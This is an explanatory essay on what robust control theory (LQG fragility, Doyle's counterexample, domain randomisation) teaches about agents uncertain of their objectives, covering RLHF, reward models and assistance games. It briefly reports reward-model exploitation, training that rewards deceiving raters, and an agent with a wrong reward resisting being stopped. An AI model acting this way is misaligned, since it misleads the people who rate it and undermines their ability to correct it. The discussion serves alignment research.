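# What robust control teaches agents that are uncertain about their objectives

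## Two kinds of uncertainty: the model and the objective

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that designs controllers to work on every system in a stated set, because a designer's mathematical model never matches the real machine exactly. It has precise ways to specify how wrong a model may be, and theorems about what a controller can still guarantee within that error. People who build artificial agents may also be unable to state exactly what they want from an agent, even when they have a good description of its surroundings. An agent that optimises a slightly wrong objective can do harm while every part of it works as designed. How much the tools of robust control help with an uncertain objective depends on how similar the two problems are.

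### A feedback loop

A car's cruise control illustrates the parts of a control system. The car is the *plant*, the physical system being controlled. A sensor measures its speed, and the *controller* compares that measurement with the speed the driver set and opens or closes the throttle. Hills and headwinds are *disturbances*, outside influences that change the speed. The parts form a loop because each throttle adjustment affects the speed the sensor measures next. A *cost* measures performance as a number, for instance the squared speed error plus a penalty for throttle effort, summed over the trip.

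Feedback lets a controller work without knowing everything about the system it controls. In their introductory textbook on feedback, Åström and Murray simulate a car accelerating from 25 to 30 metres per second. They vary its mass from 1,000 to 3,000 kg, and the same control law brings every version to the new speed within about five seconds. But feedback can also amplify disturbances. Engineers call a loop *stable* if bounded disturbances produce bounded errors. In an unstable loop, a small disturbance grows each time it goes round, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and howls.

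A little arithmetic shows how a wrong model turns a good loop into a bad one. Let $e_t$ be the speed error at step $t$, let the controller apply the correction $-k e_t$, and let $b$ measure how strongly a correction moves the car. With a disturbance $d_t$, the next error is

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - bk)\,e_t + d_t .$$

Errors die away when $bk$ lies between 0 and 2. Suppose the designer's *nominal model*, the single description used for the design, is a 3,000 kg car, and the designer picks $k$ so that $bk = 1$. An error then vanishes in one step. On a 1,000 kg car each correction has three times the effect, so $bk = 3$ and the multiplier $1 - bk$ is $-2$. An error of 1 metre per second becomes $-2$, then 4, then $-8$. A controller tuned on the light car and fitted to the heavy one is sluggish but stable, because it multiplies each error by two thirds. *Model uncertainty* is this gap between the nominal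 model and the real plant. Even a controller that is optimal for its nominal model may tolerate almost none of it. Engineers found this with LQG, the standard optimal design for linear plants with noisy measurements.

### Decision processes and rewards

AI researchers usually describe the same loop as a *Markov decision process*. It has states $s$, actions $a$, a transition model $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a *reward function* $r(s,a)$ that gives a number to each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came earlier. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards along the way, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to make the expected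 return large:

$$J(\pi; P, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat as the example. The state is the room temperature, and the action is turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The physics of the room determines $P$. An engineer would call the room the plant and minimise a cost, which is the reward with its sign flipped. The reward has no term for fuel or wear, so a policy that constantly switches the heater on and off scores as well as one that switches it rarely, provided the temperature stays in range, and nothing in the mathematics shows that this is a mistake.

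For a chatbot nobody can write the reward as a formula at all. Developers therefore learn one from people, by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt $x$ and pick the better. A *reward model* $r_\phi$, itself usually a neural network, then learns to score answers so that the winners come out ahead. The usual training loss, which *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) sets out, is $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y^w) - r_\phi(x, y^l)\big)$, where $y^w$ is the preferred answer, $y^l$ the rejected one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Finally the developers train the language model, which is now the policy, to produce answers that score well:

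$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The subtracted term is there because the reward model has errors, and a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit them, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The term charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, often the same language model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the price. The measure of movement is the *KL divergence*,

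$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} .$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If the reference gives two answers 50% each and the new policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the divergence is not an ordinary distance, which would be the same in both directions. It is infinite if the policy can produce an answer that the reference never would.

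Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training process that also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. He notes that standard RLHF has no state transitions, since each episode ends after one prompt and one answer. The uncertainty is therefore almost entirely about the objective, because there is very little plant to model incorrectly.

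### The same problem with different letters unknown

In both problems, the aim is to find a policy $\pi$ that makes $J(\pi; P, r)$ large when either the model $P$ or the reward function $r$ is uncertain. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes robust control as maximising a policy's lowest expected reward across a specified set of models. The counterpart for objectives fixes the model and maximises the policy's lowest expected reward across a specified set of reward functions.

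| | Robust control | Uncertain objective |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | reward $r$ (or cost $-r$) | model $P$ |
| In doubt | model, somewhere in a set $\mathcal{P}$ | reward, somewhere in a set $\mathcal{R}$ |
| Score of a policy | $J(\pi; P, r)$ for each $P$ in $\mathcal{P}$ | $J(\pi; P, r)$ for each $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$ |
| Worst-case design | $\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi; P, r)$ | $\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi; P, r)$ |

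The division is not strict. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies* also cites work from 2000 by Givan and colleagues that puts upper and lower bounds on rewards as well as on transition probabilities, so the mathematics of reward sets is not new. Still, it is much easier to bound a measured payoff than to bound what a person wants.

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell criticises AI, control theory, economics, statistics and operations research for studying how to achieve objectives while assuming that the objectives are "simply implanted into the machine". This seems right as a description of the theory. A practising engineer does revise the cost function after watching the car lurch, but does so outside the optimisation, and the theorems about the controller take the final cost function as given.

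The two columns of the table become more alike if we treat the unknown objective as a hidden part of the state. Suppose the thermostat's owner wants either 66°F or 74°F and the thermostat does not know which. Call the wanted temperature $\theta$ and make the state the pair (room temperature, $\theta$). The heater changes the room temperature, while $\theta$ stays fixed. The reward is now a single, fully specified function of the state, equal to 1 when the two entries differ by at most two degrees. The only uncertainty is about $\theta$, which the thermostat cannot observe. A process in which the agent sees only part of the state, or noisy signals of it, is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent acts on a *belief*, a set of probabilities for the possible values of the hidden part.

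*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved a general version for assistance games, in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. Every such game has an equivalent single-agent POMDP whose number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible rewards. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) had studied a closely related problem, in which a helper opens doors for someone whose destination it doesn't know. Although the hidden goal never changes, the paper proved that finding good policies is PSPACE-complete in the worst case, the same difficulty class as for general POMDPs, even when the surroundings are deterministic. The hard cases are unusual, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too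 late to help.

The same reformulation works when the plant is unknown. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds the unknown parameters of the transition model to the state and again gets a POMDP. *BADDr* (2022), which is about learning unknown dynamics, assumes a known reward but notes that an unknown reward could be added to the state too. A survey section in *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats unknown transitions and unknown rewards together, using the same added variables.

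The two kinds of uncertainty still differ formally in one way, because $J$ is linear in $r$ but not in $P$. Suppose a robot earns 1 if a part survives two steps, the part survives each step with the same unknown probability $p$, and $p$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The expected reward is one half, but plugging in the average $p$ gives one quarter. When the reward is uncertain instead, plugging in its average gives the exact answer. So, as Russell observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a problem with uncertainty about the objective that nothing can resolve reduces to an ordinary problem with one average objective. He adds that this reduction is invalid once further evidence about the objective may arrive.

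### Evidence, scale and membership

The two problems differ in what counts as evidence. An engineer can learn about a plant by applying an input and recording what happens. Bernat, Chen and colleagues, in *The driver and the engineer*, did this with a small simulated system. They injected random inputs, fitted the dynamics by least squares and computed the best controller for the fitted model, with a quadratic cost fixed throughout. When the plant was barely controllable and the samples were small, many of the resulting controllers were unstable on the true system. Most of those unstable controllers looked better than the optimal one, with *estimated* costs below the lowest cost that any controller can achieve. More data closed the gap between estimated and true costs, which the experimenters could check by evaluating the same cost on the true plant.

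No sensor measures $\theta$, so an agent must infer the objective from what people say and do, using some account of how people act. Without one, it could not distinguish someone who always picks the better option according to $r$ from someone who always picks the worse option according to $-r$, because the two behave identically. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even if the observer assumes the person acts optimally, many reward functions generally fit the same behaviour. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) does not assume optimal behaviour, and its assistant must infer a person's reward and biases together from the same actions. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, the assistant observes only the person's actions. The evidence can also be corrupt in a way that a speedometer reading rarely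 is. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) warn that human raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, so training on their ratings can reward deception. They add that RLHF does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about what its user wants.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes *empirical* uncertainty, where a designer is unsure how the world works, from *specification* uncertainty, where the designer has not had time to write down what they could in principle write down. Doubt about transitions can be of both kinds. Doubt about the reward is only specification uncertainty, because the paper assumes that a person given enough time could state their own preferences. That assumption is generous, because what a person prefers during an experience can differ from what they prefer in memory, and preferences change over time, as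 Rohin Shah notes in a summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible*.

A less obvious difference is scale. Two rival models of a car are evaluated with the same cost function, so their costs can be compared, but two rival reward functions need not share units or a zero point. Suppose options A and B are worth 10 and 6 under one hypothesis, and 2 and 5 under another. A worst-case designer picks B, since its worst value is 5 and A's is 2. Now add 10 to both values under the second hypothesis. B is still better than A by 3 under that hypothesis, but the worst values are now 10 for A and 6 for B, so the designer switches to A. Reward models learned from comparisons leave this kind of constant undetermined. The loss given in *Equilibrate RLHF* depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every answer's score doesn't change it. Any method that compares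 values across hypotheses therefore needs to get a common scale from somewhere else.

A robust guarantee applies only if the truth is in the set of possibilities it covers. A guarantee for every car between 1,000 and 3,000 kg does not cover a car of 4,000 kg, but the designer can look up the maximum load, weigh some cars and test both extremes. A set of reward functions can be checked only indirectly. If a person's choices look very unlikely under every reward in the set, the true reward may be missing, or the model of how the person chooses may be wrong. This matters because an agent that is certain of a wrong reward may press on when people want it to stop, as Shah explains in discussing a paper by Ryan Carey. According to Shah, Russell's answer is never to give any hypothesis zero probability, and to expand the set when its members explain the data badly. Shah thinks this could work in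 principle but doubts that it is computationally feasible.

These differences matter for proposals to borrow from control theory wholesale. *Out of Control* (2025) argues that AI alignment lacks formal guarantees and that control theory could help to supply them, partly because robust control copes with "unmodelled dynamics or unforeseen inputs". Both of those are doubts about the plant. Three questions show whether a particular tool reaches doubts about the objective as well:

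- Does the tool have an exact definition when the unknown is a reward function?
- Do the premises of its theorems still hold there?
- Has anyone tested it in experiments on agents with uncertain or learned rewards?

Worst-case design meets the requirement for a definition, since the bottom row of the table provides one. Its premises are harder to meet, because someone must supply the common scale and a reason to believe that the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$. An experiment can show that the method helps on particular tasks even if nobody can defend those premises, but it does not establish the theorem's guarantee.

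## Why optimal controllers for a known model turned out fragile

From about 1959 to the mid-1970s, many academic control theorists worked on controllers that are optimal for a given mathematical model. Their standard design, LQG, was easy to compute and provably the best for its model. Engineers who tried it on realistic problems were often disappointed. In 1978 John Doyle, who was working for Honeywell, showed that LQG does not guarantee any tolerance of modelling errors.

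### Controlling and estimating a linear plant

In a *linear* plant, doubling an input doubles its effect. Let the vector $x_t$ hold the plant's state, for instance an aircraft's roll angle and roll rate, and let $u_t$ be the control input. Then

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t ,$$

where the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the plant and $w_t$ is *process noise*, meaning random disturbances such as gusts. The designer chooses two weighting matrices, $Q$ and $R$, and minimises the long-run average of $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$. With one state and one input this is $qx^2 + ru^2$, so $q$ is the price of being off target and $r$ is the price of effort.

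If the controller measures the whole state exactly, the problem is the *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR. The best policy is $u_t = -Kx_t$, with

$$K = (R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A, \qquad P = A^\top P A - A^\top P B\,(R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A + Q .$$

The second equation is a *Riccati equation*, which a computer solves quickly. Leaving noise aside, the lowest cost still to come from state $x$ is $x^\top P x$, where $P$ is the equation's solution. This formula comes from dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. Recht (2026), in *Maximum Principles*, notes that the method also works with a few discrete states and actions but is effectively impossible to carry out for everything else. Designers therefore look for a solvable problem "close enough to what you really want". The weights $Q$ and $R$ are often tuning parameters, and few engineers would defend them as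 an exact statement of anyone's preferences.

Sensors rarely measure everything. Suppose they deliver only $y_t = Cx_t + v_t$, where $C$ picks out the measured quantities and $v_t$ is sensor noise. The *Kalman filter* keeps a running estimate $\hat{x}_t$ of the state:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = A\hat{x}_t + Bu_t + L\,(y_t - C\hat{x}_t).$$

The first two terms predict the next state from the model, and the last corrects the prediction using the gap between the actual and expected measurements. The correction gain $L$ is larger when process noise is large compared with sensor noise, because the prediction should then get less weight.

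The *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) problem combines all this for normally distributed noise. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) gives its solution as $u_t = -K\hat{x}_t$. The designer computes $K$ as if the state were fully measured and $L$ without considering the cost, and the two together are optimal. This is the *separation principle*. It is an exact case of certainty equivalence, since the controller acts on its best estimate as if the estimate were the truth.

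### The margins behind the confidence

Engineers had long measured a loop's tolerance of error by its margins. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the loop's strength can increase or decrease before the loop becomes unstable. The *phase margin* is how much extra lag the loop can take before it becomes unstable, measured in degrees, where 60 degrees is a sixth of a cycle.

A continuous-time LQR system stays stable if the gain falls by up to half or rises without limit, or if the phase shifts by up to 60 degrees. According to the lecture notes *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR*, these margins hold for any linear system and any weights that satisfy the standard LQR conditions.

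A plant with one state shows where the factor of one half comes from. Let the state change at the rate $\dot{x} = ax + u$, with $a > 0$, so that it grows if nobody intervenes. For the cost $qx^2 + ru^2$ the optimal gain is

$$K = a + \sqrt{a^2 + q/r},$$

which is always more than $2a$. If the real input is $m$ times the commanded one, the loop obeys $\dot{x} = (a - mK)x$ and is stable whenever $m > a/K$. That threshold is always below one half, and there is no upper limit.

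The general proof uses the *loop transfer function* $L(j\omega)$, a complex number that gives the change in size and timing of a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ after one trip round the loop. (This $L$ is unrelated to the filter gain.) A loop is on the edge of instability when $L(j\omega) = -1$, because the wave then sustains itself. For LQR with a single input, $|1 + L(j\omega)| \ge 1$ at every frequency, so the curve traced by $L(j\omega)$ never comes within distance 1 of $-1$. Any crossing of the negative real axis is therefore at $-2$ or further left, and halving the gain can at worst move it to $-1$. Where $|L(j\omega)| = 1$, the curve is at least 60 degrees away from $-1$, because a point at distance exactly 1 from both $0$ and $-1$ forms an equilateral triangle with them.

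The guarantee weakens when the controller acts in steps. The cruise control with $bk = 1$ is the LQR solution for that car when throttle effort carries no penalty, and it becomes unstable once the gain more than doubles.

Flight engineers still value LQR's guaranteed stability margins. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR-based design with a backstepping design for an aircraft prone to rolling oscillations. Both had equally large margins on the plant studied, but the LQR margins at the control inputs are proven for every flight condition, which is useful because a production design has many. The proof doesn't extend to the sensors once the design includes a disturbance estimator. The yaw-rate measurement then has an upper gain limit of 32 decibels, a factor of about 40, which is still large.

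Doyle (1996) recalls in *Robust and optimal control* that critics faulted LQG for neglecting stability margins, and that its proponents responded by citing the LQR guarantees as signs of inherent robustness. That response left out LQG's filter, but it was tempting because LQG uses the same gain $K$ as LQR.

### Disappointments in the 1970s

Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, write that the shift from optimality to robustness began in 1975 in Michael Athans's laboratory at MIT. Athans had been a leading proponent of LQG and was the consultant on a classified study of an LQG controller for a Trident submarine. In simulations of moderately rough seas, the submarine unexpectedly surfaced. An LQG design study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also had disappointing results. Its report acknowledged "certain theoretical weaknesses" and a need for common-sense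 changes to the purely theoretical design.

Safonov and Fan blame inadequate attention to stability margins in both cases. That diagnosis is plausible but retrospective, and it comes from an editorial whose first author took part in the events. The submarine study was classified, and the failure occurred in simulation. The F-8C design switched between several models as it flew, so it could have failed for other reasons. A later detail favours caution over optimality. Halpern and Moore (2026), in *Gunter Stein, control systems and theory expert, dies at 84*, report that people labelled Stein's F-8 design for Honeywell the "most conservative" of the candidates, and that it was the only one to pass a flight test.

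In 1971 Rosenbrock and McMorran warned that LQG theory ignored the essential requirement that a system stay stable when loop gains change, and Athans wrote that the most pressing need concerned modelling inaccuracy. But most doctoral students in control no longer studied the older methods built around stability margins, and textbooks by then treated the phase margin as only a rough aid for predicting how a loop would respond.

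In 1975, Athans's student P. K. Wong proved that LQR stays stable when the gains in all input channels are simultaneously halved or increased without limit. By 1976, Safonov and Athans had extended the result to phase shifts of up to 60 degrees. E. J. Davison introduced the word "robust" into control theory the same year. The best guarantees for LQR therefore appeared just as practitioners were losing faith in LQG, and no one yet knew whether LQG had any guarantees.

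### Doyle's counterexample

The abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, is three words long: "There are none." The proof is a plant with two states:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v .$$

Left alone, both states grow. The same process noise $w$, of intensity $\sigma$, enters both of them, and the sensor measures only $x_1$, with noise of intensity 1. The cost is $q(x_1 + x_2)^2 + u^2$. For this problem the LQG solution has a short form. The controller applies $u = -f(\hat{x}_1 + \hat{x}_2)$, and the filter corrects both estimates by $d\,(y - \hat{x}_1)$, with

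$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}.$$

Now let the real input be $m$ times the commanded one, while the filter still assumes $m = 1$. The loop can be stable only if two coefficients of its characteristic polynomial are positive:

$$1 + (1 - m)\,df > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)\,df > 0 .$$

Take $q = \sigma = 60$, so that $f = d = 10$ and $df = 100$. The first condition becomes $m < 1.01$, so a 1% rise in gain brings the loop to the edge of instability, and any larger rise makes it unstable. The second condition requires $m > 0.92$, and a full stability test raises this lower bound to about 0.93. With exact measurements of both states, LQR with the same $f$ remains stable for any $m > 0.2$.

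At exactly $m = 1.01$ the loop can get stuck, which shows how such a small gain error can destabilize it. Suppose the true state is $(-10.1,\ 10.1)$ and the filter's estimate is $(-10,\ 11)$. The estimates sum to 1, so the controller commands $-10$ and the plant receives $-10.1$. This input exactly cancels the growth of $x_2$, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ cancel in the first equation, so the state stays fixed. The estimate stays fixed too, because the filter's prediction and correction cancel. With slightly more gain, the state would grow instead. The controller responds to the sum of two large numbers of opposite sign, so modest errors in the estimates are enough to get that sum wrong.

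Stability allows less and less extra gain as $q$ and $\sigma$ rise:

| $q = \sigma$ | $f = d$ | Largest tolerable rise in gain |
|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 4 | 6.25% |
| 5 | 5 | 4% |
| 60 | 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 0.09% |

A larger $q$ penalizes error more heavily relative to control effort, and a larger $\sigma$ means that the designer assumes more process noise. Doyle remarked that control folklore treated increasing either one as an informal way to make a loop less sensitive, but in this example it makes the loop more fragile. Decreasing them does not fix the design either, since even the best case in the table would be unacceptable in most machines.

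### Where the inference breaks

An LQG controller minimises the expected cost on its nominal model and, under the standard conditions, is stable there. Like any stable linear loop, it also stays stable under sufficiently small changes to the plant. But to conclude from this that the controller will work on the real plant, one needs a tolerance fixed in advance, such as 5% in gain, and Doyle's example shows that no such tolerance holds for LQG designs in general.

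Noise in the model cannot stand in for the model's errors, because noise enters the loop from outside and its size doesn't depend on what the controller does. A gain error multiplies the controller's own action, so its effect returns through the sensor and produces more action. A gain error can therefore make a stable linear loop unstable, which bounded noise cannot do. The folklore also assumed otherwise, and this premise is probably what made it attractive, since a designer who assumes a lot of noise seems to be admitting a lot of ignorance.

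The last premise, that combining good components produces a good controller, fails for robustness. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) notes that the Kalman filter guarantees low sensitivity to disturbances, but that neither this guarantee nor LQR's margins extend to the combination. The separation principle is a theorem about expected cost on the nominal model, so it doesn't cover margins.

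In the same example, an error in the *objective* does much less damage than an error in the plant model. Suppose that the plant model is exact, that $\sigma = 60$, and that $q = 60$ correctly expresses what the owner wants. With the right weights, the average cost is 8,000. A designer who sets $q$ ten times too low gets a true cost of about 9,850, which is 23% worse, and one who sets it ten times too high gets about 10,800, which is 35% worse. The loop is stable in both cases, whereas an error of just over 1% in the plant makes the cost infinite.

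This follows because expected reward is linear in the reward function. For a fixed policy, the score changes in proportion to a change in the weights, so no finite change can make a finite score infinite. Multiplying the whole cost by a positive number doesn't change the optimal policy. The comparison understates the harm of wrong objectives in one respect, because every cost in this family penalizes moving $x_1 + x_2$ away from zero. If the owner wanted the plant held somewhere else, LQG would hold it steadily in the wrong place, and a margin calculation would not detect the error.

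An objective that puts too much weight on performance also leaves less room for errors in the model. The designer who sets $q$ ten times too high gets $f = 26.6$, and the tolerable rise in gain falls from 1% to under 0.4%.

Doyle's result is more relevant to uncertainty about objectives when an agent infers what a person wants from how the person reacts to it. Such an agent also combines an estimator with a controller, and an error in its model of those reactions is inside the feedback loop. The theorem itself doesn't apply, since a person is not a linear plant with a known quadratic cost. But it does show that optimal inference followed by optimal action need not tolerate errors in the model.

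### Checking margins and repairing the filter

Doyle advised testing the margins of each specific design, as designers using older methods already did. The lecturer in an undergraduate course from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) similarly tells students that because state-space methods such as LQG produce a controller very easily, students should spend the time saved on verifying that it is a good one.

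The check has to cover errors that occur together. In 1979 Doyle gave an example in which testing one loop at a time wrongly suggested that the system was robust. Recht's *Structured Uncertainties* (2026) gives a simple numerical example of the same problem. The system tolerates errors up to a factor of 2 if they change all channels equally, but only 0.004 if errors can leak from one channel to another.

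Doyle also suggested a repair, which was to give up some of the filter's optimality by designing it for fictitious noise. This sounds like the folklore he had just refuted, but the difference lies in where the noise enters. In the counterexample it enters both states equally. Suppose the designer instead tells the filter that noise enters only $x_2$, where the control input acts. The filter now corrects $\hat{x}_1$ with the gain $k_1 = 2 + \sqrt{2 + 2\beta}$, where $\beta = \sqrt{1 + \sigma}$, and the upper limit on $m$ becomes

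$$m < 1 + \frac{\beta}{k_1 f}.$$

With $q = \sigma = 60$ again, the loop is stable for gains from about 0.69 to 1.13, a much wider range than the earlier 0.93 to 1.01. Raising $\sigma$ now helps, and at $\sigma = 10^6$ the loop stays stable even if the gain triples. But to correct its state estimates, the filter then multiplies the difference between the measured and predicted output by about 47 for the first state and 1,046 for the second, where the original filter used 10 for both. It therefore passes much more sensor noise into the control input.

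Engineers developed this idea in the 1980s as *loop transfer recovery*, but it can't help every plant. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* that some badly conditioned systems, and some that are hard to observe, are not robust under any controller.

The problem persists in practice. Each detector at LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, has more than 300 feedback controllers, and people tune the loops by hand. MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, used LQG to find the lowest noise that any controller could reach in one of the mirror-alignment loops. The optimal solutions were at the edge of stability, where a small change in the instrument could make them unstable, so they combined LQG with H-infinity control, which limits the worst-case response. The resulting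 controllers had acceptable, adjustable stability margins.

### The same fragility in reinforcement learning

Venkataraman and Seiler used Doyle's plant to test whether a designer could avoid the problem by learning a controller directly from experience, with no explicit model to be wrong. They converted the plant to 0.1-second time steps and set $q$ and $\sigma$ to 1,000. With the exact model, LQG tolerates a gain increase of only 0.07% and a phase shift of only 0.07 degrees.

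They then treated the problem as reinforcement learning with partial observations. The policy had four adjustable numbers and received only the measurement $y$. A simple search started from 30,000 random settings and improved each by 100 steps of gradient ascent. The best policy's cost was 8.3% above the optimum, and it was almost as fragile, tolerating a rise in gain of only about 1.1% and a phase shift of about 0.33 degrees. To save computation, they calculated expected rewards and gradients exactly, whereas a real learner would have to estimate them from trials. The fragility therefore comes from the objective that the learner optimises, and more data would not remove it.

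The fragility did not require an unstable plant or a policy that could copy LQG. In their second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, Venkataraman and Seiler restricted the policy to third-order controllers, so it could not reproduce the fourth-order LQG controller. Across 25 runs, with a reward that did not favour robustness, some learned controllers were nearly as fragile as LQG and others had usable margins.

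To make the learned controllers more robust, Venkataraman and Seiler multiply the control input in each training trial by $1 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a random number between $-b$ and $b$, and optimise the average reward over all these altered plants. They tried values of $b$ from 0 to 0.4. Larger values gave larger margins on both plants but worse nominal performance. More process noise during training would have made the controller in Doyle's example less robust. Reducing the reward for suppressing disturbances does help there, but they warn that such changes to the reward can have counterintuitive effects on harder problems.

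Varying the plant during training is called *domain randomisation*. Venkataraman and Seiler gave numerical results and left the theory to later work. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) provides some of that theory, but it covers data requirements rather than margins. With a suitable choice of random plants, the method's excess cost eventually shrinks as fast as that of certainty equivalence, which designs for the best-fitting model. Explicitly robust design has a weaker bound in the long run but can stabilise the plant from a coarser estimate, so it is attractive when data are scarce.

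Fragility also makes a good controller harder to learn from data. Lee and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much worse than optimal a linear controller performs when it is learned from a fixed set of recorded data, whatever the learning method. The bound is high when performance is very sensitive to parameters that the data barely reveal, as in variants of Doyle's plant. Giving the learner a longer history of measurements, a common technique, doesn't overcome this limit. They conclude that designers should choose experiments that reveal the parameters the task depends on, and should sometimes redesign the plant.

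### Is optimisation the wrong foundation?

Ben Recht of Berkeley argues in *At least it's an ethos?* (Recht, March 2026) that optimal control fails as a universal account of decision-making. The exact problems become impossible to solve when there are many stages, and are PSPACE-complete at best when measurements are uncertain. An approximate solver may be solving some other problem, and nobody can tell which. LQR is the tractable exception, but its celebrated margins were "a bit of a mathematical illusion", because they vanish once the controller has to estimate the state. A designer who only minimises cost gets a low-cost but fragile system. In Recht's view, real robustness comes from engineering expertise and from years of simulation and pilot programmes.

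On Doyle's later account, however, the fault in LQG was that its optimisation problem did not include model error. In 1996 he was at least as harsh about the old guarantees as he had been before, calling them "of no practical value", but he also reported that the distinction between optimal and robust control had effectively disappeared. The general solution of the H-infinity problem first required heavy new mathematics, but researchers later simplified it with Riccati equations and other standard tools of optimal control.

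Input perturbations in training and the LIGO design support Doyle here, since both fix the fragility by optimising with the missing uncertainty included. With LIGO, engineers who tune by hand can also use the fragile optimum to see how much improvement remains possible, and so when to stop.

Recht accepts that designers can build robustness into the problem, though this adds computation and conceptual complexity, and he regards optimal control as useful scaffolding for local design decisions. His stronger point is that somebody has to think of everything that matters and write it into the cost function, the constraints or the solution method. Venkataraman and Seiler could perturb the input gain because Doyle had already shown that it was the weak spot. An optimiser doesn't protect against what its designer left out, whether that is a change in the plant or a preference.

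## What an agent that averages over possible objectives does

A designer who cannot write down the right reward function can give the agent several candidates, with a probability for each, and have it maximise its expected return across all of them. Russell observed that, without further evidence about which candidate is right, this is the same as maximising a single average objective, which can be proved in two lines. Averaging over the candidates therefore does not by itself make the agent cautious.

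### Averaging the rewards

Let $\mu$ be the agent's probabilities over reward functions, and let $\bar r(s,a)$ be the average under $\mu$ of the reward for action $a$ in state $s$. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\mu}\big[J(\pi;P,r)\big] &= \mathbb{E}_{r\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \bar r(s_t,a_t)\Big] = J(\pi;P,\bar r).
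\end{aligned}$$

The second line swaps the two averages, which is valid because the true reward function doesn't affect which states and actions occur. The transitions don't depend on it, and neither does a policy that receives no information about it. Every policy therefore has the same score on both sides, so the same policy is best.

Suppose a delivery robot gains 1 by crossing a lawn, and believes there is a 1% chance that the owner would count the damage as a loss of 50. Crossing is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot crosses. If the possible loss were a hundred times larger and a hundred times less likely, the average would still be 0.5 and the robot would still cross. Uncertainty alone does not make the robot cautious, because it acts as if the average reward were the true one. This is certainty equivalence for objectives, with the average reward serving as the estimate.

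Averaging also needs the candidate objectives to be on a common scale, though it requires less comparability than worst-case design does. Adding a constant to every option's value under one hypothesis doesn't change the ranking, but multiplying those values by 1,000 lets that hypothesis dominate the average.

The proof fails once the agent can observe something that depends on the true reward, such as a person's reaction. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that receives an order at each step and can follow or ignore it. When the steps are independent and the reward is linear in its unknown parameters, the best agent still acts on the average of the possible rewards, but it recomputes that average after every order. Different reactions then lead to different actions, so the agent can benefit from waiting for a reaction. Any caution in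 this design must come from the value of the information in that reaction.

### Assistance games and the off switch

In an *assistance game*, the person and the agent share a reward function that only the person knows. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) writes the reward as $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ is the person's action, $a^R$ is the agent's action and $\theta$ is the person's goal. It assumes that both players know the probabilities the agent initially assigns to the possible goals. The person's best action can depend on what the agent currently believes, because the agent can also learn about $\theta$ from that action.

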